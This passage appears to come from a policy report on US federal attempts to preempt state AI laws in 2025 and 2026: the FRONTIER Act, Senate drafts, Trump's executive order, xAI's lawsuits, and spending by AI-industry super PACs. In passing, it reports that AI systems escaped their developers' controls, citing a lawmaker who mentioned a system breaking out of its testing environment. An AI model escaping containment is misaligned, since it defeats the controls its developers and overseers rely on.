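| Chatbot rules that protect minors | Unenforceable, except for criminal penalties | Stands | Stands under a specific carve-out |
| General ban on housing discrimination | Stands | Stands | Stands |

The word "new" in the July bill makes it unclear whether the bill would preempt existing frontier AI laws. Trahan's office writes that the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which suggests that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements. A state could answer that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law took effect in January 2026. King, who favors the bill, describes it as overriding "new state laws". The sponsors' explanation would help a company argue in court that existing laws are preempted, but the June draft used the words "continue in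 effect" to settle this question, and the July bill omits them.

If the sponsors' reading is right, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one began. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework and get their first audit. The preemption section has no delayed start, and a federal statute normally takes effect when the president signs it. Congress could prevent this gap by adding one sentence to the bill.

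The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ calculations. For developers below that threshold, the FRONTIER Act works like a permanent moratorium on one kind of state rule. If a smaller model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, its developer would have no duties to the Commerce Department under the bill, and a state could not require the developer to disclose the risk.

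King also notes that the thresholds would let a research company spend well over $10 billion, earn no revenue, and escape the top tier. He objects that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

In other areas, the states would keep more power than they might expect. The clause does not plainly forbid a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. But the carve-out for rules on the use of AI would not protect the ban, because it excludes duties on developers concerning a model's release. A company would probably use the reasoning in *Geier*, the airbag case, to argue that the ban was an obstacle to the federal system of emergency orders. California's protection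 for whistleblowers would probably survive, since it concerns how a company treats its employees.

State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but states could not strengthen them. The attorneys general could opt in to receive the assessment reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per day. They could not sue a company while the US attorney general had a case against it over the same violation, and if the federal government filed second, the state's case would have to wait.

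#### How critics responded

The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption won over several critics of the June draft. According to King, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft "net-negative as written" but the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the new bill because it left intact state authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

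Carson's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, remained opposed to the preemption. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had barred companies from retaliating against whistleblowers, but the sponsors removed that protection. Carson was willing to accept preemption under a comprehensive federal law, but he apparently did not think this bill was comprehensive enough.

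The sponsors promoted the bill to different audiences in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", while Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

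The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's proposal

By September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had not published a text, so the terms could still change.

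According to the aides, the bill would create a duty of care requiring AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and their developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would apply to the most capable models, which Reuters said come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It would also override state AI laws, though it is unclear how many.

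A duty of care might cost developers more than any of the House bill's paperwork requirements. A company required to publish a framework knows when it has complied, but it can never be certain that a court will find its design careful enough. The effect would depend on who could enforce the duty. If only the federal government could sue, a company would face a single regulator with its own priorities. If victims could also sue, insurers and juries would help define safe design.

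The talks had stalled over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had canceled a committee vote that was due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and in September he said the committee might take up AI that month. He was now negotiating over a federal power to block models. Fifteen months earlier, he had been trying to get states to stop enforcing their AI laws in return for broadband money.

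In October, Politico published the next draft, a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Hashim's verdict is harsh, but the draft suggests that even a company known for supporting regulation preferred weaker requirements in exchange for preemption than Obernolte and Trahan had proposed. Anthropic is not among Leading the Future's backers, so its draft is not evidence of what the network would accept.

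### The turn toward floors in November 2026

On November 19, sixteen days after an election that gave Democrats control of the next Congress, Trahan proposed revised provisions for the FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws in force. On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline, which would also keep stronger state laws in force. Both proposals would therefore set a federal minimum.

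Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could not make its audits more demanding than the federal ones. If the federal rules were only a floor, Illinois could do so, and New York could bring back the $30 million penalty it dropped in 2026. Developers would then have to meet the federal rules and check whether any large state had gone further.

Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stronger than the federal rule. New York has a short deadline for reporting incidents but defines them narrowly. A federal rule with a longer deadline and the FRONTIER Act's broader definition would be weaker on timing but stronger on coverage. The sensible approach would be to compare the rules one provision at a time and require companies to follow the stricter version of each. Unless Congress wrote that into the statute, companies and states would probably fight over it in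 court.

A federal floor would also not give Leading the Future the uniformity it has asked for, because companies would take on new federal duties on top of the state ones. The group has reason to prefer the July bill, despite its strict duties, if it mainly wants uniformity, but it has reason to dislike both the floor and the July bill if it mainly wants less regulation.

### The proposals compared

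| Proposal | State law preempted | Duration | Carve-outs | Federal duties | Type | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of nearly all AI-specific laws | 10 years | General laws, criminal penalties, laws that ease AI deployment | None | Moratorium | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill attempt, late 2025 | Enforcement of state AI laws | No agreed text | No agreed text | No agreed text | Moratorium under discussion | Left out of the bill |
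| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | General laws, laws on deployment and use | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, licensed assessors | Ceiling that expires | Rewritten as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | General laws, use of AI, minors, state procurement | As in June, in three tiers, plus emergency orders | Ceiling on three subjects | Referred to two House committees |
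| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unclear | Not public | Not public | Duty of care, power to block models | Apparently a ceiling | Under negotiation when reported |
| Revised FRONTIER provisions, November 2026 | No stronger state laws | Does not arise for stronger laws | All stronger state laws | A revised version of the July bill's | Floor | Proposed November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | No stronger state laws | Does not arise for stronger laws | All stronger state laws | Federal AI safety rules, in outline | Floor | Outline published November 19 |

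### What preemption has come to cost

The sponsors of these bills have had to offer more federal rules in exchange for preemption. In 2025, they offered no federal rules and lost. A year later, Obernolte proposed audits and licensed assessors in exchange for preempting state laws on development for three years. When that didn't win enough support, he and Trahan added emergency orders and limited the preemption to three subjects. The Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty of care.

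July's FRONTIER Act offered companies less relief from state laws than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years. A developer worried mainly about Illinois's audits might prefer the July bill, because it still covers audits and would spare the company another fight in 2029. A developer worried about state rules on training data would have preferred the June draft.

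The increase is partly due to the need for Democratic votes. To pass, a bill has to satisfy both Democrats such as Ted Lieu, who want federal rules in exchange for preemption, and Scalise, who insists on overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act came closest to satisfying both, with the duties Lieu wanted and at least some of the preemption Scalise wanted.

But bargaining is probably only part of the explanation. AI systems became much more capable during these eighteen months, and some escaped their developers' controls. Houchin, a Republican, cited one such escape as a reason to regulate and did not present the duties as a concession to Democrats. Some of the federal rules might have appeared in these bills even if no one had wanted to preempt the states. If so, supporters of preemption conceded less than it appears from the table.

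Unlike the earlier bargain, the November proposals would impose the federal duties and let states set stricter rules. Democrats have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for those duties now that they will control both chambers in January. They will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so he can ask for preemption in return for signing any safety law. Senate Republicans will also be able to filibuster federal minimum standards, just as Democrats could filibuster a moratorium on state AI laws.

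None of the bills had become law by December 7, 2026. On that date, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte would do so from the minority, and Trahan's party would decide which version reaches the floor.

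## Executive action against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, nine days after Steve Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill. Congress had not passed a preemption statute, so Trump directed federal agencies to use their existing powers and two of his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

### Why an order cannot preempt state law

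The Supremacy Clause does not mention presidential orders. An executive order instructs officials who work for the president, not state officials such as Colorado's attorney general. The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling on Mexican prisoners and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because neither a treaty nor Congress had authorized his directive.

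A president can still act against state laws indirectly. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down. An agency can issue a regulation that preempts state law if Congress has given it the authority. Officials can attach conditions to grants where the statute allows them. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating a task force does not change any company's duties until a judge grants an injunction.

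### What Trump told the agencies to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Officials are to assess state laws against that standard, but a judge can't strike down a state law for being too burdensome unless it conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal rule.

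| Instruction | Deadline | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department has backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department: publish a review naming "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no published list known |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to the states named | March 11, 2026 | No notice as of September 29 |
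| All agencies: consider similar conditions on discretionary grants | None | No sign of money withheld as of June |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a disclosure standard that preempts state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline does not start without the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed statement; comments due July 31 |
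| White House advisers: recommend a preemptive federal law | None | Framework released March 20 |

Much of the rest of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list of state laws. Without it, the FCC has no deadline to meet and the broadband rule has no states to exclude. But the order lets the Justice Department's task force challenge any state AI law that the Attorney General considers unlawful, whether or not it is on the list, although JD Supra describes a sequence in which Commerce first refers a law to the task force.

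### Colorado and Minnesota in court

The Attorney General set up the task force a day before the deadline, in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April, the Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 AI act, the only state law that Trump's order had singled out. This was the administration's first step in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Axios asked the department whether the case was part of the task force's work and got no immediate answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

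In its announcement, the Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument has little to do with differences between state laws. If it is right, Colorado's act would still be unconstitutional if every state adopted it, and a federal law with the same terms would be open to a similar challenge.

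No judge has decided whether it is right. The April 27 order that stopped Colorado from enforcing the act (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) followed a joint motion by xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who all expected the legislature to change the law. It also applies to any replacement passed in the same session. The order gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after the state finishes writing its rules, and it covers violations up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. If Colorado adopted its final rules on December 15, xAI could wait until January 12 to file, so the pause would run past January 1, when the replacement is due to take effect.

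The replacement probably removes most of what the department objected to. Colorado is therefore the closest the administration has come to success, though the lawsuit was only one reason for the rewrite.

xAI has fared worse in Minnesota. The state banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page from a lawyer's tracker of such cases, gives the timeline. xAI sued on free speech grounds on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused an emergency order on July 31. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 20 that the Justice Department had since filed in support of xAI. The judge also refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day.

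The judge's main reason was that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests heavily favored the state. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so xAI could still win on that issue.

The Minnesota filing also seems to conflict with an earlier White House promise. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the White House had promised not to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. A ban on software that makes fake nude pictures of real people comes close to that description. The order's exception for child safety would not have stopped the department from filing, because it limits only what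 Trump's advisers may propose to Congress.

In the same June story, the AP found no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to challenge a state AI law in court. That is true only if joining someone else's suit does not count, because in both known cases a company sued first and the federal government took its side. Joining existing suits is a cheap way to litigate, but it leaves the choice of target partly to xAI, and neither suit concerns the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

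### The list and the broadband money

Commerce was supposed to identify, at a minimum, state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and state laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that would violate the Constitution. The administration says some rules against discrimination do the first. The frontier laws could fall into the second group because they require companies to publish safety frameworks, though a lawyer for California would answer that states have long made companies disclose risks.

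Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had published nothing. Any list will be awkward to write because including a law that Republican legislators passed would antagonize allies, while leaving such laws off would let Democratic states argue that the selection was political.

The list might have been frightening because of the money at stake. In 2021 Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program to extend internet service. S&P Global estimated that about $21 billion would be left over after planned construction, and Trump told Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part not meant for building networks. When Senator Cruz tried something similar in 2025, he asked Congress for $500 million. Trump was using a sum roughly forty times as large without asking Congress.

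That is also the plan's legal weakness. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but it must state them clearly, and the 2021 law does not mention AI. The law lets the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, approve other uses of the money that further the program's goals. Approving what a state may buy is different from deciding which unrelated laws it may keep. Trump's lawyers evidently saw the problem, because the order excludes states only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A second provision asks agencies to consider offering discretionary grants to a state that signs a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while the money lasts. That condition would face the same problem wherever Congress had left no room for it.

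No court has had to decide any of this, because the notice has not appeared. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials missed. They had expected to publish the guidance in March. In April the Commerce Secretary said it would take two months, and in June the head of NTIA said "this summer". Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that NTIA opened another round of construction grants in early September but left other uses to later guidance. Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that state officials had mixed feelings about it.

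No state is known to have lost broadband money over an AI law, but every state has been waiting for the money, including those that have taken no action on AI. Republican senators including Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy signed the September letter demanding answers. In late September, the first-round awards for California and Illinois still lacked a final step. Roll Call does not connect these delays to AI, though both states have frontier AI laws, and it does not list New York, which has a similar law, among the unfinished cases.

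### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC issued a proposal about four months late, based on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the agency would pursue AI companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones. PPC Land sets out how this could lead to preemption. A state law against algorithmic discrimination might prompt a developer to change accurate outputs to avoid liability. If the developer did so without telling customers and kept selling the system as accurate, it would be deceiving them, whatever its motive. Obeying the state law would then mean breaking the federal one, so the federal law would preempt the state law.

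The argument is weakest where it assumes that the developer changes its model quietly. A developer could tell customers that it adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law, and it would then deceive nobody and could obey both governments. The FTC would have to rely on the looser obstacle test, and its own statement wouldn't help much in persuading judges. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the preface to a regulation, that its rules preempted state lawsuits, and a policy statement is hardly a stronger basis for deference.

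News From The States reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited comments on what he called "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups argued that the FTC cannot preempt laws Congress has not displaced, and that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate (EFF, 2026). The administration itself accuses states of interfering with AI companies' speech.

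EPIC (2026) worried that companies might stop following state laws because they feared an FTC case. That could happen even if the legal theory is bad, since a company's lawyers may prefer not to test it. For now, there are few state laws to test it on. The Institute for Law & AI had presumed that this part of the order was aimed at Colorado's 2024 act and similar laws, but Colorado replaced that act before the comment period closed.

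### Did the order discourage the states?

AP's reporting suggests that the executive order has not deterred states from legislating on AI. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The Illinois sponsor of SB 315 dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent", and Governor Pritzker signed her bill a few weeks later. But by Brennen's count, states had enacted slightly fewer AI laws by July 1 than by the same date a year earlier. AP also noted that legislators had moved to narrower bills. The order may have contributed to that shift, but governors of both parties had already been pushing for narrower bills.

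Private pressure may have done more than the formal instructions. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, and described the calls to legislators as a "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy. Republican legislators have political reasons to listen to these calls, whether or not federal law preempts their bills. The calls are less useful in Democratic-led states such as California and New York.

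### The National Policy Framework of March 2026

In his order, Trump told David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They were not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The White House released the resulting four-page recommendations on March 20, 2026. Axios called them more a list of priorities than a prescriptive plan.

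The framework would have Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States also could not penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for things that are legal without it. They would keep their general laws, including those that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. The White House asked Congress for protections for children, creators and free speech, but not for a new federal AI regulator.

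Illinois's audits would clearly be preempted. It is less clear whether California's new rule against firing a worker based solely on an AI system's output would survive. Employers may lawfully fire people without using AI, so a company could argue that the rule burdens a lawful activity, and the outcome would depend on what counts as an undue burden. State child safety laws are also less secure than the order's carve-out implied. A state's ban on child sexual abuse material would plainly survive because it is a general law, but Congress would have to say whether a law written specifically for chatbots that talk to minors survives.

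On catastrophic risk, the framework would work much like a moratorium, because it would remove state laws on frontier AI without creating comparable federal duties to publish safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors. House sponsors later offered far more than the framework did. The administration has kept asking Congress for a law, and in June it told AP that it was "eager to work with partners" on the framework. By then, the first bipartisan House draft was already under attack from both parties.

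### Leading the Future and the White House

Leading the Future and the administration often make similar arguments. In his order, Trump complains of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that hurts start-ups, and says a national framework will help America win the AI race. The group's leaders have complained of a patchwork since its launch, and the group praised the March framework. Fortune expected the group to align with Sacks, and Nathan Leamer's White House photograph and the advertisement backing Trump's national standard are consistent with that.

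All this is good evidence that the two agree. It is weaker evidence that they planned something together, and weaker still that one changed what the other did. The shared vocabulary proves especially little, because the Chamber of Commerce and many of the technology industry's lobbyists use the same words. Election law's restrictions on coordination do not stop the group's staff from discussing policy with officials.

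NBC News reported in October 2025 that the group's launch had irritated the White House. Officials disliked its plan to support Democrats as well as Republicans, and its choice of Vlasto, a former aide to Chuck Schumer, as co-leader. If those officials had helped plan the launch, they would have had little reason to be annoyed by either. The report doesn't rule out contact with Sacks, whose priorities may have differed from those of Trump's political staff, and it doesn't cover what happened afterward. Leamer's photograph, from November, shows only that he was let in, though the network may have been repairing the relationship by then.

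The dates suggest that the White House influenced the group rather than the reverse. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a month before the group's launch, the administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* covers the December order as part of that plan's progress. The group first plainly demanded preemption six days after Trump's own appeal, but it could have been preparing that campaign for weeks, so the order of events doesn't establish who influenced whom. Still, the group can hardly have originated the policy, since the White House had adopted it before the group existed.

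Andreessen Horowitz, one of Leading the Future's donors, supported preemption before the network launched and has its own connections to the administration. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a White House adviser on AI, and some of the network's donors have also given to Trump's committees. If the industry shaped the December order, it probably did so through people like these. Showing that it did would require drafts, meeting records or testimony from someone involved.

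The group and the White House also differ. Vlasto has cited the group's support for New York's final RAISE Act, which requires the kind of company disclosures that Trump told the Commerce Department to examine. He asks for a "strong and smart" framework where Trump asks for a "minimally burdensome" one, although these slogans are weak evidence of a policy difference. A more substantial difference is that the group funded Democrats even though this annoyed the White House. It had good reason to, because a preemption bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate that Trump could not deliver.

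## What the campaign finance records show

On January 30, 2026, Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million. The same day, its lead super PAC reported receipts of $50.3 million. NOTUS explains that the larger figure was the network's own total and included its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Nonprofits do not report their receipts to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so outsiders can check only part of the total.

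### Where the $125 million was

The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 to American Mission. With the $50.3 million, the three federal super PACs had received about $51 million from outside donors by the end of 2025. No federal filing accounts for the other $74 million.

The network also said it had $70 million in cash at the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the combined cash of the groups that report to the FEC at $49.6 million. The remaining $20 million or so was held elsewhere, presumably most of it by the nonprofit Build American AI.

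The announced $125 million probably included pledges that donors had not yet paid. If donors had paid all of it, the network would have spent $55 million in its first four and a half months. The super PACs' filings could account for only about $1.5 million of that, so the nonprofit would have had to spend the rest by December 31. Its one known large purchase was a $10 million campaign that began in late November.

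| Date | Network's own total | Outside money reported by its federal super PACs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $125 million | $51 million | $74 million |
| End of March 2026 | More than $140 million | $76 million | At least $64 million |

In the spring, reported receipts rose by $25 million in three months, but the network's own total, which Axios reported in April, rose by only about $15 million. This also suggests that the January total already included some of the new gifts as promises. Promises don't explain all of the difference between the two totals, though, because Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the end of August.

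Transformer reported that the lead committee had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, while NOTUS reported $5 million. The same filings don't fit the $5 million figure. The committee had raised $50.3 million and had $39.3 million left, so it had paid out $11 million. Of that, Think Big and American Mission got $5 million each, which left $1 million for everything else.

Later accounts also use the figure of $125 million, but with a different meaning. *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC in May, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, and $25 million from the Brockmans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, likewise cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million. But Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that by March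 31 the lead committee had raised $75.5 million, spent $24.4 million, and had $51.1 million left. If it had raised $125 million, it would have had about $100 million left. The firm's $50 million and the founders' $50 million are probably the same money. When a company taxed as a partnership makes a contribution, federal rules also attribute it to the partners, so one contribution can be listed twice.

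### Four people and one nonprofit

The venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, and again on February 11, 2026, according to Citation Needed. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on September 12, 2025. The four donors supplied $75 million of the $75.5 million that the lead committee had raised by March, with two-thirds coming from Andreessen and Horowitz. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

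No gift of that size followed in the spring. The committee sent its affiliates $20 million in the second quarter, and its cash fell by almost exactly that much, to $31.5 million, Axios reported in July. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an article in The Intercept, quotes a spokesman for Public First, the rival network, who said in October that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away". Public First has an interest in saying so, and the donors may have been giving to the nonprofit instead.

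Greg Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). He and his wife together had given the same amount to Leading the Future. The MAGA Inc. gift should not be counted in the network's totals, but any account of the donors' influence over the White House would have to consider it alongside the network's spending.

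### The method borrowed from Fairshake

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, operated in 2024. The PAC built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted regulation the industry disliked, and gave generously to allies and potential allies in both parties. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) finds that the AI donors are "closely tracking" this model.

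PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tally of FEC filings through November 11, 2026, counts $36 million in independent expenditures by the Leading the Future network's federal super PACs for or against 51 candidates. The super PACs spent $27.9 million supporting candidates, an average of a little over half a million dollars each, and $8.2 million opposing one candidate, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores.

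The imbalance makes sense if the money is meant to influence people who never receive any. A member of Congress who hasn't thought much about AI can see that the network helped friendly colleagues in both parties and that one critic faced millions of dollars in attacks. If those attacks make others cautious, the network doesn't have to attack a second critic. It also doesn't need the candidates it supports to win because of AI, or even to mention it.

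Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI super PACs and found that most did not mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Both groups are affiliates of Leading the Future and were spending its money. Public First's super PACs also ran opposite messages about Trump in Texas, where they supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

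### The New York 12th District primary

Bores was one of many Democrats running to replace Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, seven months before the primary.

Unusually, Leading the Future's early ads were about AI law. One warned of a "chaotic patchwork", which was close to the argument the network was making to Congress that month.

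Both sides spent most of their money late. The network had spent over $2.4 million against Bores by early May, according to Campaign Legal Center. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, counted $2.86 million in FEC data through May. The final total was $8.2 million, so nearly two-thirds was apparently spent in the last few weeks. Over the same period, AI groups' spending in support of Bores rose from $4.16 million to more than $13 million.

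Nearly all of the money supporting Bores came through Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's committee for Democrats. PaidForPolitics puts the total at $15 million. Sledge reports $21.3 million from the two networks combined, which implies about $13.1 million for Bores after subtracting the money spent on attacks. The PAC's second-quarter cash flow fits the lower figure better, since it took in about $13.3 million from its affiliates and its balance hardly changed. Bills it paid after June could explain some of the difference.

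On either count, Bores had considerably more AI money behind him than against him, but he lost to fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the totals give little reason to think that its spending decided the race. The attacks may have hurt Bores, or voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Axios wrote after the primaries that candidates were not "definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone".

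The attacks also made Bores much better known as an advocate of AI regulation, and he told The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue. They also drew in money from the other side. By PaidForPolitics' count, Public First's super PACs put more than half of their $26.8 million for the whole cycle into supporting Bores, which left less for candidates elsewhere. There is no evidence that Leading the Future planned to drain its rival's funds this way.

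It is harder to tell whether the attacks on Bores frightened other legislators. Illinois legislators had seen months of them by the time they passed their own, stricter frontier safety law almost unanimously. But a state legislator may feel less exposed than a candidate for Congress, and the network may have deterred some people from introducing bills at all, which spending records can't show.

The race doesn't settle the question about preemption either. Bores had written a state AI law and was proud of it, which made him as natural a target for a group that wanted less regulation of any kind as for one that wanted to end state AI laws.

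### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First is structured like its opponent. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values for Republican races, and $1 million to a bipartisan committee called Public First PAC, according to Koltai's review of FEC filings.

Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic had given it $20 million by the spring of 2026 and $40 million by November. Sledge reports that the company gave on the condition that its money not be spent on elections. If that condition covered both gifts and the nonprofit kept to it, other donors must have supplied the $24.3 million that went to the super PACs. Most of their names are not public. Even with the condition, Anthropic's money can indirectly support election spending, because using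 it for issue campaigns leaves the nonprofit more of its other donors' money to spend on candidates.

Individuals at Anthropic gave directly to the super PACs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. That committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios. Employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, although OpenAI's president had helped fund the opposing network.

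In April, Brad Carson said Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash. The nonprofit had disclosed only one gift by then, $20 million from Anthropic, so at least $30 million came from donors it had not named. That makes it about as opaque as Build American AI.

### The candidates Leading the Future supported

If the network cared most about preemption, it might favor legislators who had already voted for it or who sat on the committees that would write it. The table lists the 14 candidates whom the network's federal super PACs spent the most to support. The amounts come from PaidForPolitics. The committee seats are those that House members held in January 2025, at the start of the current Congress. The last column shows how they voted on the 2025 budget bill, which contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

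| Candidate | Party and race | Support | House committee | Vote on the budget bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | R, Senate, South Carolina | $2.3 million | Not in the House | None |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | D, Illinois 2nd | $1.4 million | Not in the House | None |
| Julia Letlow | R, Senate, Louisiana | $1.2 million | Appropriations | For |
| Melissa Bean | D, Illinois 8th | $1.1 million | Not in the House | None |
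| Ben McAdams | D, Utah 1st | $1.1 million | Not in the House | None |
| Ritchie Torres | D, New York 15th | $1.1 million | Financial Services | Against |
| Jim Kingston | R, Georgia 1st | $960,000 | Not in the House | None |
| Joseph Morelle | D, New York 25th | $923,000 | Appropriations, House Administration | Against |
| Andy Barr | R, Senate, Kentucky | $883,000 | Financial Services | For |
| Amanda McKinney | R, Washington 4th | $779,000 | Not in the House | None |
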